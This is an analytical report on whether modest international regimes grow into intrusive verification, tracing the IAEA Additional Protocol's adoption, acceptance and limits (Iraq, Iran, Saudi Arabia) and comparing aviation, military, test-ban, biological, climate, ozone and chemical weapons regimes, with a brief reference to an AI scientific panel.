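The atomic bomb was an earlier shock, and it came when no nuclear agency existed. Hatz reports Zaidi and Dafoe's view that the bomb made governments take seriously, between 1944 and 1951, proposals that would normally have seemed naive or extreme. None of them led to international control. American–Soviet rivalry may be enough to explain that failure, but if an inspectorate had already existed, governments would at least have had the less ambitious option of expanding it.

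### The agency without Iraq

The agency's record in the 1980s suggests that it would have carried on as before if inspectors had never uncovered Iraq's programme. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 because it suspected a weapons programme, newspapers reported nuclear smuggling, and Saddam Hussein spoke publicly about his nuclear ambitions. Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* says that none of this led to extra scrutiny and that inspectors were not allowed to use press reports in their assessments. In the year before the Gulf War, other governments were intercepting Iraq's purchases of centrifuge equipment, but they gave the agency no evidence pointing to particular sites.

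Without the Iraqi shock, the agency would probably have carried on much as before, at least for a few years. North Korea might then have caused a similar shock in 1993. But without its experience of swipe sampling in Iraq, the agency might have missed North Korea's deception. Even if the agency had found the deception, defenders of the old rules could have pointed out that the rules had worked.

The combined explanation therefore fits the evidence best. Iraq created a demand for wider access that twenty years of routine inspection under the 1971 rules had not. The existing agency then made a worldwide response practical and probably much quicker. Even so, nearly six years passed between Blix's report on Iraq and the Board's approval of the protocol, and the talks almost failed in the final year. If governments had needed to build an agency first, they might well have lost interest before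 they finished.

### The limits of the case

This gives the incremental thesis some support, but the agency's inspections were already intrusive. Governments had let its inspectors into their reactors long before 1991, and the protocol let the inspectors see more. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a body that only writes assessments or collects voluntary reports would ever acquire inspectors. An AI scientific panel lacks most of what the IAEA contributed in the 1990s, including trained inspectors and binding agreements.

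The agency's access also did not grow steadily. The 1971 rules narrowed the access that the Statute had promised, and the protocol restored only part of it. A supporter of the incremental thesis could answer that narrower access was necessary to cover all the nuclear material in a country, and that this coverage later made the protocol worth having. That is a reasonable defence of the 1971 bargain, but it doesn't show that the bargain led to the protocol, since the agency left so many of its remaining powers unused.

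Governments used those neglected powers as an argument against new ones, which gives the substitution thesis some support. India and Pakistan told the Board in 1992 that the agency should enforce its existing measures better before adding more. Hooper says that other governments kept telling Blix he already had all the authority he needed and should simply use special inspections. In Hooper's view they missed the point, because a right of access was no use until the agency knew where to look. These objections delayed the protocol but did not stop it. It's also doubtful that governments would have accepted wider inspections sooner if the 1971 system had never existed, given how hard industrial countries had fought to limit that system.

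The case gives least support to the view that trust between states leads to inspection. Governments asked for wider access because one of them had deceived the rest. They did need some confidence in the inspectors, who would see more of their commercial secrets, and the agency's long habit of caution may have reassured them. If so, the same caution that helped Iraq hide its programme also made governments more willing to give the agency new powers. This is a guess, because Rosenthal and colleagues do not mention such confidence among the reasons the talks succeeded.

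## How widely has the Additional Protocol been accepted, and has it held?

After the Board approved the model text in May 1997, each government still had to conclude its own protocol with the IAEA and bring it into force. By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had done so, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), which would bring the total to 146.

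Governments joined at a steady rate until 2012 and much more slowly afterwards. The table below combines two sources. *IAEA Safeguards Additional Protocol*, a paper from the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT), gives the number of protocols in force in January 2009. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* gives dates for each state up to the end of 2024, when 155 states had signed and 143 had a protocol in force.

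| Period | Protocols newly in force | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 to early January 2009 | 89 | 7.6 |
| Rest of 2009 to end of 2012 | 30 | 7.5 |
| 2013 to 2024 | 24 | 2.0 |

The rate fell partly because most willing governments had already joined. But even strong supporters were slow to join. The United States signed its protocol in June 1998 but did not bring it into force until January 2009. Germany, Belgium, Japan and Canada, which had all resisted parts of the new system, had joined by 2004.

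The total makes acceptance look broader than it is, because it includes the Holy See, Monaco and Palau, which have little or nothing to inspect. The Australian paper offers a better measure. In January 2009, 65 NPT members without nuclear weapons had significant nuclear activities. Of these, 47 had a protocol in force, 12 had signed one or obtained the Board's approval for one, and six had done neither.

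After a protocol enters into force, inspectors use it to work toward what the agency calls the "broader conclusion", that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. According to the EEAS figures, the agency has reached that conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others that have both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol.

### The states outside

The six states in the Australian paper were Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. Sixteen years later, none of them had signed an Additional Protocol. Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, don't have one either, and Iran has signed one but not ratified it.

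Brazil opposes making the Additional Protocol, a voluntary measure, the standard for IAEA safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace. Egypt has long said that it will accept no new nuclear obligations while Israel stays outside the NPT. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2009, so the protocol is not the main issue there for now.

Some governments that accept the protocol agree with Brazil that joining is legally voluntary. South Africa has had one in force since 2002 and wants every state to join, but voluntarily. A draft final document for an NPT review conference likewise described joining as "the sovereign decision of any State".

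### Why the others joined

Some governments signed the Additional Protocol under pressure, after their countries' secret weapons programmes were exposed. Libya signed in March 2004, three months after renouncing its programme. Iraq signed in 2008, under the government that replaced Saddam Hussein's.

Other states accepted the protocol because they wanted nuclear trade. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Iran and the Additional Protocol* (2015) lists this as one of two common motives, along with wanting to strengthen the non-proliferation system. The United Arab Emirates signed in April 2009, while arranging nuclear cooperation with the United States. India accepted a protocol after negotiating a similar deal, though critics consider its version of the protocol weak.

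The European Union's fifteen members signed Additional Protocols in September 1998, and all of them took effect on 30 April 2004. Countries that later joined the Union acceded to the same text.

Reputation probably mattered too, although its effect is harder to trace. The EU calls the combination of a comprehensive agreement and a protocol "the current verification standard", and few governments want to fall short of a standard that most of the world has met. A country with no nuclear industry has to do very little to meet it, so Downs and his co-authors would see little depth in such a promise.

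Members with substantial nuclear industries have not faced a large increase in inspections either. The IAEA has used a revised method to plan its work in 45 states with protocols, and in almost all of them it expects to make the same number of field visits as before, or fewer.

Governments mostly joined the Additional Protocol because they wanted reactors, belonged to the European Union or had a damaged reputation to repair, and little of this resembles trust growing gradually.

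### A supply condition with a way around it

Suppliers could in principle have required every customer to accept the protocol. The Australian paper argued in 2009 that they should, and that there was no valid reason to wait. Suppliers came closest in 2011, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group made the protocol a condition for exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce bomb material.

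That rule leaves suppliers free to sell reactors and fuel to countries without a protocol. The Arms Control Association (2026), an American advocacy group, explains that the rule is also nonbinding and that a customer that does not yet have a protocol can qualify through other suitable safeguards, including a regional accounting system approved by the IAEA's Board. Argentina and Brazil already had such a system, under which they check each other's nuclear material. Both belong to the suppliers' group, which decides by consensus, so either could have blocked a stricter rule.

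Competition gives suppliers another reason not to insist on the protocol. Saudi Arabia has invited Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two power reactors, and can therefore look for the least demanding seller. In the United States, a section of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2020 in effect requires the protocol for new nuclear cooperation agreements, but a president can avoid the requirement by sending Congress a report that justifies the exception.

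### Iran accepted the protocol twice and dropped it twice

Iran signed its Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily until February 2006, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran stopped when the IAEA's Board reported it to the Security Council. It resumed in January 2016 under a nuclear deal with the major powers, but still didn't ratify the protocol.

In 2018, President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, although Iran was complying with it. In February 2021, after almost three years of American sanctions, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, as its parliament had ordered.

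Inspectors could still visit declared nuclear plants. But the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) explains that they could no longer enter the workshops that make and test centrifuges, so the agency does not know how many centrifuges Iran has. Iran also stopped sending early designs for new plants, a duty the Board had introduced after the discoveries in Iraq.

The effect became clear in June 2025, when Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had to cancel their planned visit because Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

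The strikes also stopped most ordinary inspection. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its comprehensive safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

Diplomats tried twice to restore access. In September 2025 the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting every declared facility. Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the same day the Board demanded a full account of the country's uranium.

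The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a war that was still going on in November. An interim accord between Washington and Tehran in June revived hopes of inspection, and Grossi said that complying with it would require access. But Kelly (2026) reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* that an Iranian deputy foreign minister had just said there were no plans to admit inspectors.

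In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. By November, inspectors had visited only one facility since the first strikes, the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. The agency could not verify what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Grossi has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

The agency's report of 13 November gave Iran's reasons for refusing. Iran said that talks on inspection could not resume while the American president was making "persistent, explicit, and public threats" against its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press story *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026). Iran also said it was committed to full safeguards once conditions allowed.

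Iran went further in a statement to member states on 18 November, saying that the United States, as a Board member, would learn what inspectors found and that there was no guarantee it would not use the information for further attacks. The next day the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that nothing technical prevented inspectors from returning, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

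Iran's argument describes a real danger, although it is also convenient for a government that had been restricting inspectors for four years before the first strike. If Iran showed inspectors where it keeps the uranium, it would also reveal the location to a country that has bombed it twice. This is an unusually clear example of the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

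In response, the agency encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures", which could lead back to normal safeguards and build confidence for a wider agreement, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This applies the incremental thesis to a country where the agency already has a legal right to inspect.

The agency's list shows only Iran as having stopped applying the protocol, and Iran had never brought it into force. No country that brought the protocol into force appears to have abandoned it. That is encouraging, although few of those countries have faced anything like Iran's circumstances. Ratification might not have preserved inspectors' access in Iran anyway. Iran's comprehensive agreement has been in force since 1974, and the agency insists that Iran cannot suspend it, but most of its nuclear facilities are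 closed to inspectors.

### Saudi Arabia's partial version

For more than a decade, the United States and Saudi Arabia failed to agree on nuclear cooperation, partly because Saudi Arabia refused the Additional Protocol. Earlier American administrations had required enhanced safeguards or a promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel as a condition of any deal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. Marco Rubio, now secretary of state, co-wrote a bill that would have required both the safeguards and the promise.

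The two governments signed an agreement in July 2026 that required neither. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises a "decades-long, multi-billion-dollar partnership". The partnership could include enrichment in Saudi Arabia if a two-year study finds that it would be commercially viable. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, notes that the United States has never supplied enrichment technology under such an agreement.

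The two countries negotiated a separate safeguards agreement for the IAEA to apply in place of the protocol. Much of it follows the protocol, including the descriptions of buildings, the ten-year plan and the short notice for inspections. But these rules would apply only at "covered sites", where the two countries work together. The protocol would also cover the rest of the Saudi programme and give the IAEA a way to follow up on suspicions about undeclared places.

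Grossi has defended the Saudi arrangement while admitting that it gives the IAEA less power than the Additional Protocol would. In September he called the protocol the "ideal setup" but said the agency would have very similar powers over enrichment, reprocessing and related work, according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026). On 18 November he called the terms "a very satisfactory outcome" for this particular agreement and said he hoped Saudi Arabia might accept the protocol later. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* notes that he is running for UN secretary-general and needs the United States at least not to oppose him.

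Critics mainly object that the extra inspections would take place where cheating is least likely. A government that wanted a secret enrichment plant would not build it on a site it shared with American companies. The Arms Control Association therefore thinks the agreement cannot show that Saudi Arabia has no undeclared nuclear activities. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has given grounds for this worry by saying that his country would develop nuclear weapons if Iran did, but there is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its NPT commitments.

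The critics are right about the gap, and Iraq's plant at Tarmiya shows why it matters. Grossi's defence is stronger if the alternative was no extra access. Saudi Arabia used to have an old exemption for countries with very little nuclear material, which suspended most of the agency's rights to inspect. It gave up the exemption in the year to June 2025, and the new agreement would give the agency more access.

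The deal may still fall through. In mid-November it had not cleared Congress, and Trump has said it depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The IAEA's Board must also approve the safeguards text before any joint nuclear work begins.

If it does take effect, the lower level of inspection will have remained an accepted alternative because the higher one was voluntary. Saudi Arabia broke no rule by refusing the protocol, so the United States could drop its demand without excusing a violation. At the end of 2024, 47 states had a comprehensive agreement and no protocol, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. It would be new, however, for the protocol's main sponsor to help one of them acquire the most sensitive nuclear technology.

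This only partly supports the substitution thesis. The older agreement made the compromise easier to defend, but there is little sign that it caused Saudi Arabia's refusal or that Saudi Arabia would have accepted the protocol without it. The protocol also improved the compromise, because negotiators could borrow its notice periods and reporting duties. The larger risk is that other customers can now ask for the Saudi terms, and the United States will find it harder to insist on the full protocol.

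## What happened in other regimes that began with modest functions?

Several other regimes began with less intrusive access than the IAEA, which had inspectors from its early years. The regimes for aviation safety, European military exercises and nuclear test detection began with reports or data exchanges and later gained stronger checks. Reporting on biological weapons and greenhouse gases has gone on for decades without leading to inspections. The ozone treaties quickly became stricter but never needed inspectors, and the Chemical Weapons Convention had inspectors from the day it took effect.

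### Aviation waited half a century for its first audits

The governments that signed the Chicago Convention on civil aviation in 1944 promised to follow common safety standards or to report where their own rules differed. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the standards, relied on these reports, but many governments never sent any. ICAO's assembly noted in 1953 that it had little evidence of how far its members applied the standards. It raised the problem repeatedly over the next three decades but sent nobody to check.

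After several crashes involving foreign airlines, the United States' Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began visiting other countries to see whether their governments supervised airlines properly. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessments (IASA) Program* dates the formal policy to August 1992. That November, GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1992), a report by the American government's auditors, reported that nine of the fifteen countries recently visited lacked adequate supervision. The United States was refusing to admit new airlines from those countries, but it let their airlines that already served the United States keep flying, partly because it feared retaliation. The FAA began publishing its verdicts in 1994.

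Other governments accepted the need for checks on aviation safety, but they disliked leaving the checking to one country. Mondaq's *Aviation Safety Oversight* (2004), an article by aviation lawyers, traces ICAO's programme to this unease. When the programme began in March 1996, ICAO teams assessed only states that asked, funded the work with voluntary contributions from members, and showed the results only to the state concerned.

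The teams completed 67 assessments in two years and found weak supervision around the world, according to ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*. In November 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities discussed these results in Montreal and recommended compulsory audits. ICAO's assembly agreed by consensus in October 1998, and the audits began on 1 January 1999.

Assad Kotaite, the president of ICAO's council, told Warwick of *Flight International* that nobody had questioned the $5 million cost and that ICAO itself had started the move to compulsory audits. Neofunctionalists would expect international officials to start such a move, though Kotaite had an obvious interest in crediting his organisation.

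ICAO required every state to sign the same agreement without changes. In 1999 it gave other members only a summary of each audit, but from 2004 it gave them the full report. ICAO says that by January 2025 it had carried out audits or related checks in 187 of its 193 member states. FlightGlobal reported that in October 2001, weeks after the 11 September attacks, members voted to consider security audits on the same model.

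This case supports the incremental thesis better than any other. The same organisation, with the same members, took each step, and the voluntary assessments produced the evidence that persuaded governments to accept compulsory ones. But fifty years of self-reporting had achieved nothing similar. The move toward intrusive functions began only when a country with a huge travel market started making its own checks and turning airlines away.

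The access was also easy to grant. ICAO's auditors examine how a government licenses pilots, approves aircraft and supervises airlines. They do not audit the airlines themselves, and they see few military or commercial secrets. A government that did well in the audit could expect its airlines to fly to more places.

### Soviet generals and foreign observers

Thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975. It included confidence-building measures, which are exchanges of information or contact that reduce suspicion, usually without verification. A state would give 21 days' notice of any military exercise involving more than 25,000 troops, and could choose to invite foreign observers. Mutz (2016) notes that vague language about confidence and cooperation was common throughout the Helsinki process, and these measures were not much firmer.

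The same governments met in Stockholm in January 1984 to negotiate a stronger agreement. They spent most of the first eighteen months arguing about what the conference was for. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted political declarations, while NATO members wanted specific military measures. Serious drafting began at the end of 1985, and agreement looked possible only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated that it would accept on-site inspection.

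CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) provided for advance notice of military activities, annual calendars and observers. It doubled the notice period to 42 days, lowered the threshold for notice to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and made observers compulsory at larger exercises. A government that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection and send inspectors into the country within 36 hours. The other government could not refuse, but no state had to accept more than three inspections a year.

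The Soviet Union had never before accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. In November 1990, NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited their tanks, artillery and aircraft and let inspectors count them.

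The text of the Helsinki measures clearly helped, because the Stockholm negotiators used it as a template. They kept the provisions for advance notice and observers, but required longer notice and made observers compulsory.

There is much more doubt about whether it also made the Soviet Union willing, because gradual and direct methods both made little progress before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and both worked afterwards. The Stockholm conference started before he took power and succeeded after. A more direct attempt to cut forces in central Europe began in 1973, ran into trouble over data and inspection, and ended in 1989 without an agreement. But in 1987 Gorbachev's government accepted inspection in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, even though no earlier exchange of notices had prepared the ground.

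Eleven years of notices may still have helped in a smaller way, by keeping a forum open until a willing leader came to power. But the access was not permanent. Russia suspended its participation in the 1990 treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

### The seismologists' long rehearsal

Scientists advising the nuclear powers had argued since 1958 about whether they could tell an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes a British proposal from that year for 160 to 170 listening posts on land. The system would have recognized about 90% of the earthquakes that were as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to examine the rest, which the Soviet Union estimated at 20 a year and the United States at 100. Governments never built the system, but the estimates show how better instruments could reduce the number of inspections a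 treaty needed.

Occasional meetings of experts continued until July 1973. Two researchers at Sweden's defence research institute, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, then concluded that such meetings would never produce a working system. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate. Sweden proposed this to the disarmament conference in Geneva, which created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976.

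The group drew its members from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries. At first each station would send only a tremor's arrival time, size and other basic features, often by telex. Full recordings would follow for events of special interest. The first worldwide trial, in 1984, used mostly the basic data. The second, in 1991, added full recordings sent over fast links, and centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area analysed them. By August 1991 the group had met formally 32 times, according to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991).

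The third trial ran from January 1995 to February 2000 and tested a prototype of a single international data centre, in Arlington, Virginia. More than fifty countries took part, and the centre catalogued 99,212 seismic events. It then passed its software to the new test-ban organisation in Vienna, where many of the experts became staff or national delegates.

Console belonged to the group, so his account probably reflects some pride in its work, but the transfer of software and people is strong evidence that the early work shaped the later system. That work doesn't explain why governments wanted a treaty. They began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1994, eighteen years after the group started. By then the Cold War was over, the United States and Russia had stopped testing, and countries without nuclear weapons were demanding a ban before they agreed to extend the NPT.

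Besides seismic stations, the treaty's monitoring system has sensors for radioactive particles, underwater sound and very low-pitched sound in the air. Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary, called seismic monitoring the best developed of the four methods, largely because of the group's work. Two decades of preparation evidently produced a better seismic network, but governments were willing to adopt the other three methods with much less preparation.

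India blocked the test-ban treaty in Geneva, where decisions needed consensus, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996. India can still keep the treaty from taking effect, because 44 named states, including India, must ratify it first. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). But the United States and China have never ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

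The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has not taken effect, but its sensors already work and detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect. Until then, the organisation can only rehearse them, and for one exercise it shipped 150 tonnes of equipment to Jordan. The Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026) describes the make-up of the 51-member council that would vote on each inspection request.

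The monitoring is under strain. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reported that the United States and Russia had both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that money is also a problem. Fifty years after the seismologists first met, their work has produced an excellent way to detect explosions, but there is still no right to visit the site of a suspected one.

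### Forty years of reports on biology

The members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year and widened the exchange in 1991. Their reports cover high-security laboratories, defence research, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Participation has been poor. In the late 2010s only about 80 of some 180 members filed a report in a typical year, and the share did not pass half until the early 2020s.

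Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, also found that people doubted whether the reports were complete and accurate, that the reports received little analysis, and that access to many of them was restricted. A report cannot build a rival's confidence if the rival cannot read it, and it does little to build confidence if nobody analyses it.

Governments did try to add inspection. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the secret Soviet programme, and UN inspectors later uncovered Iraq's. Government experts spent 1992 and 1993 examining 21 possible ways to check compliance, and formal negotiations on a verification protocol began in 1995. The draft combined compulsory declarations with visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches.

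The United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in July 2001. American officials argued that the protocol's site visits would fail to catch a determined cheat but could expose defence research and drug companies' secrets. Other governments also objected, including several that wanted fewer export controls, but the American decision ended the negotiations.

The American argument resembles the situation Coe and Vaynman describe, where inspection reveals too little about cheating and too much about everything else. A laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a small sample in days, using equipment that also makes vaccines. Even so, the draft's supporters thought that declarations and visits would at least make cheating harder and more expensive to hide.

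Practical experience did not settle the dispute. Britain and other countries ran trial visits to their own plants during the 1990s. The United States, Britain and Russia also agreed in 1992 to visit one another's biological sites, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years because they could not agree on access to military sites. Its collapse counts against the assumption that contact builds confidence.

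After 2001, members held regular meetings on laboratory safety, national laws and responses to disease. These meetings replaced the negotiations in practice, as the substitution thesis predicts, but they began after the protocol was rejected and so cannot have caused the rejection. The annual reports are also an unlikely cause, because they were so plainly inadequate that reformers cited them in arguing for the protocol.

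Verification is on the agenda again. In 2022 members created a working group to consider measures to strengthen the convention, possibly including legally binding ones. Its mandate covers "compliance and verification", according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). Progress has been slow. Members held no substantive discussions at their annual meetings in 2023 and 2024, according to CBW Events, and the working group's chair sent them a draft set of measures only in July 2025. The group was still meeting in August 2026, when it held its ninth session (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026).

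### Climate and ozone

The 1992 framework convention on climate change required governments to report their emissions and policies. Within a few years, expert teams were reviewing the reports of industrial countries, often visiting the country as part of the review. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave those countries binding targets and set up a committee that could penalise them for missing one. The committee's leverage was limited, and Canada withdrew from the protocol when it was on course to exceed its target by a wide margin.

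The Kyoto Protocol set no emissions targets for developing countries, and their reports remained infrequent. By the Copenhagen conference of 2009, China was the largest emitter, and the United States wanted outsiders to check China's figures. China objected on grounds of sovereignty. The two sides eventually compromised on a process of "international consultations and analysis", a phrase that avoided mentioning verification.

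The Paris Agreement of 2015 put nearly all countries under common reporting rules, with reports every two years and expert reviews. In return, governments chose their own targets and faced no penalty for missing them. Article 13 requires the system to be "non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respectful of national sovereignty. Over 23 years, the climate regime came to require more information from more countries, but its members also wrote a limit on intrusion into the treaty.

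Most of these emissions come from burning fuel, and outsiders can estimate them from trade and energy statistics. Satellites can spot large methane leaks. These methods make inspectors less useful, although they work less well for forests and farming, where even honest governments have trouble calculating emissions.

The ozone treaties moved much faster. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which set no binding limits on any chemical. Two months later British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and required industrial countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. In 1990 members agreed to end production of those chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

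The United States and the Nordic countries had pressed for cuts, and American manufacturers dropped their opposition once they expected to sell substitutes. This speed is less surprising given Murdoch and Sandler's finding that polluters were already willing to make many of the early cuts. The treaty's design helped later. Members could vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covered. They also banned trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty and paid developing countries to switch.

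Verification has changed little since the regime began. Governments report their production and trade each year, and the committee that handles breaches may gather information inside a country only if that country invites it.

A serious breach tested this arrangement. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012. Stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace a large part of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities then inspected factories themselves, and emissions fell sharply. Atmospheric monitoring had served some of the purpose of inspections, but slowly, since the illegal production lasted for years before anyone knew roughly where to look.

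The Montreal Protocol never progressed to inspections, but it did very well, and few of its members think foreign inspectors would have improved it much.

### Chemical weapons: inspectors from the first day

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, with an inspectorate ready to start work. Its members had not first run a worldwide system of voluntary reports. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but required no reports. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, did oblige its members to keep negotiating a chemical ban, so it has at least a formal link to the later treaty.

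Countries prepared during the negotiations instead. In 1973 Finland began researching how to detect chemical weapons, and it published its methods for others to use. From 1989 laboratories in several countries analysed identical samples and compared results. The Soviet Union showed foreign diplomats its chemical munitions at Shikhany in October 1987, and the United States opened one of its depots to Soviet visitors the following month.

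From 1988 many governments held practice inspections at chemical plants on their own territory. British officials also rehearsed challenge inspections at military sites. They learned that managed access could protect a host's secrets and still answer an inspector's main question. The IAEA's expert group later borrowed managed access.

The political changes were at least as important. In 1984 the United States had proposed short-notice inspections anywhere, when it could be fairly sure the Soviet Union would refuse. Gorbachev's government accepted the principle in August 1987. Iraq was using gas against Iranian soldiers, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja. By 1991 the United States was worried about its own secrets and wanted weaker challenge inspections than it had once demanded. Under the final text, a country can keep inspectors out of a disputed site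 for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country.

Unlike drug companies, chemical companies helped design the routine inspections, partly to protect their secrets and partly because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. American producers told the Senate in 1997 that staying out of the treaty would cost them exports.

By July 2023 inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention had verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. No member had ever requested a challenge inspection. The convention shows that governments can agree to inspection without first adopting a less intrusive arrangement, but reaching agreement took about twenty years of technical work and four or five years of trials.

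### The cases side by side

| Regime | First modest step | Later steps | Trigger | Who pressed | Access by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation safety | Self-reports under the 1944 convention | Voluntary assessments after 52 years, compulsory audits 3 years later | Crashes and American restrictions | United States, then ICAO officials | Audits of national regulators |
| European forces | Notice of exercises, 1975 | Inspection after 11 years, limits on weapons 4 years later | Change in Soviet policy | NATO members | Inspection rules remain, but Russia has left the 1990 treaty |
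| Nuclear test detection | Expert group, 1976 | Treaty after 20 years | End of the Cold War and the NPT extension | Sweden on methods, non-nuclear states on the ban | Sensors working, inspections not yet available |
| Biological weapons | Annual reports, 1986 | Draft protocol rejected after 15 years | Soviet and Iraqi programmes exposed | European states and others | None |
| Climate | National reports, 1992 | Binding targets after 5 years, common reporting rules after 23 | Growing evidence of warming and China's rising emissions | European states on targets, United States on reporting | Expert reviews |
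| Ozone | Framework convention, 1985 | Binding cuts after 2½ years | Antarctic ozone loss and new substitutes | United States and Nordic states | Visits by invitation |
| Chemical weapons | Research on methods, 1973 | Trial inspections after 15 years, treaty 5 years later | Change in Soviet policy and Iraq's gas attacks | Western governments | Routine and challenge inspections |

Leaving out chemical weapons, where inspection was the aim throughout, three of the six other regimes went on to acquire more intrusive functions. Six cases are too few to estimate how often modest regimes do this. Even if the six had been picked at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 12% to 88%. They are also famous partly because of their outcomes, and dozens of little-known reporting schemes have probably lapsed without being studied.

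The regimes described as having "climbed" also achieved very different things. An aviation auditor reads files in a ministry, whereas an inspector in Belarus in 1987 was watching the Soviet army. If climbing required a working right to inspect sites that a state wanted to keep secret, neither aviation nor the test ban would qualify.

### What separates the groups

The record gives only limited support to the most popular explanation for stronger checks, which is that they follow a visible failure. Crashes preceded aviation audits, and gas attacks preceded the chemical treaty. But the biological convention had two of the worst failures, in the Soviet Union and Iraq, and its members still could not agree on inspectors. The Stockholm agreement followed no particular scandal. Failure makes governments look for a remedy, but they may not like the one available.

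Rivalry is an even poorer guide to which regimes become intrusive. The most ambitious inspections covered the armies and chemical weapons of Cold War enemies. These states had the most to gain from checking on each other, as Schmitter's account of European institutions would suggest, but also the most to hide, so they made little progress until one side changed its policy. Countries that cooperated on the ozone layer had much less reason to fear one another and never asked for inspectors.

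The cases differ more clearly in how far inspection would threaten secrets. Large military exercises take place in the open, instruments can detect underground explosions from thousands of kilometres away, and an aviation ministry's licensing files contain little that a foreign army would want. Biological laboratories, however, hold commercial and defence secrets in the same rooms that inspectors would need to see. Chemical plants also hold secrets, but their owners came to accept inspection, partly because of practical experience with ways of protecting those secrets.

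A working method seems close to necessary for inspection, but it is not sufficient. By 1993 chemists could reliably identify traces of banned agents, and militarily useful stockpiles were large enough to find and count. Biologists had no equally convincing way to tell a weapons programme from a vaccine plant. Seismologists had one of the best methods, and it led to a monitoring network, but neither the American Senate nor the Chinese government has ratified the test-ban treaty.

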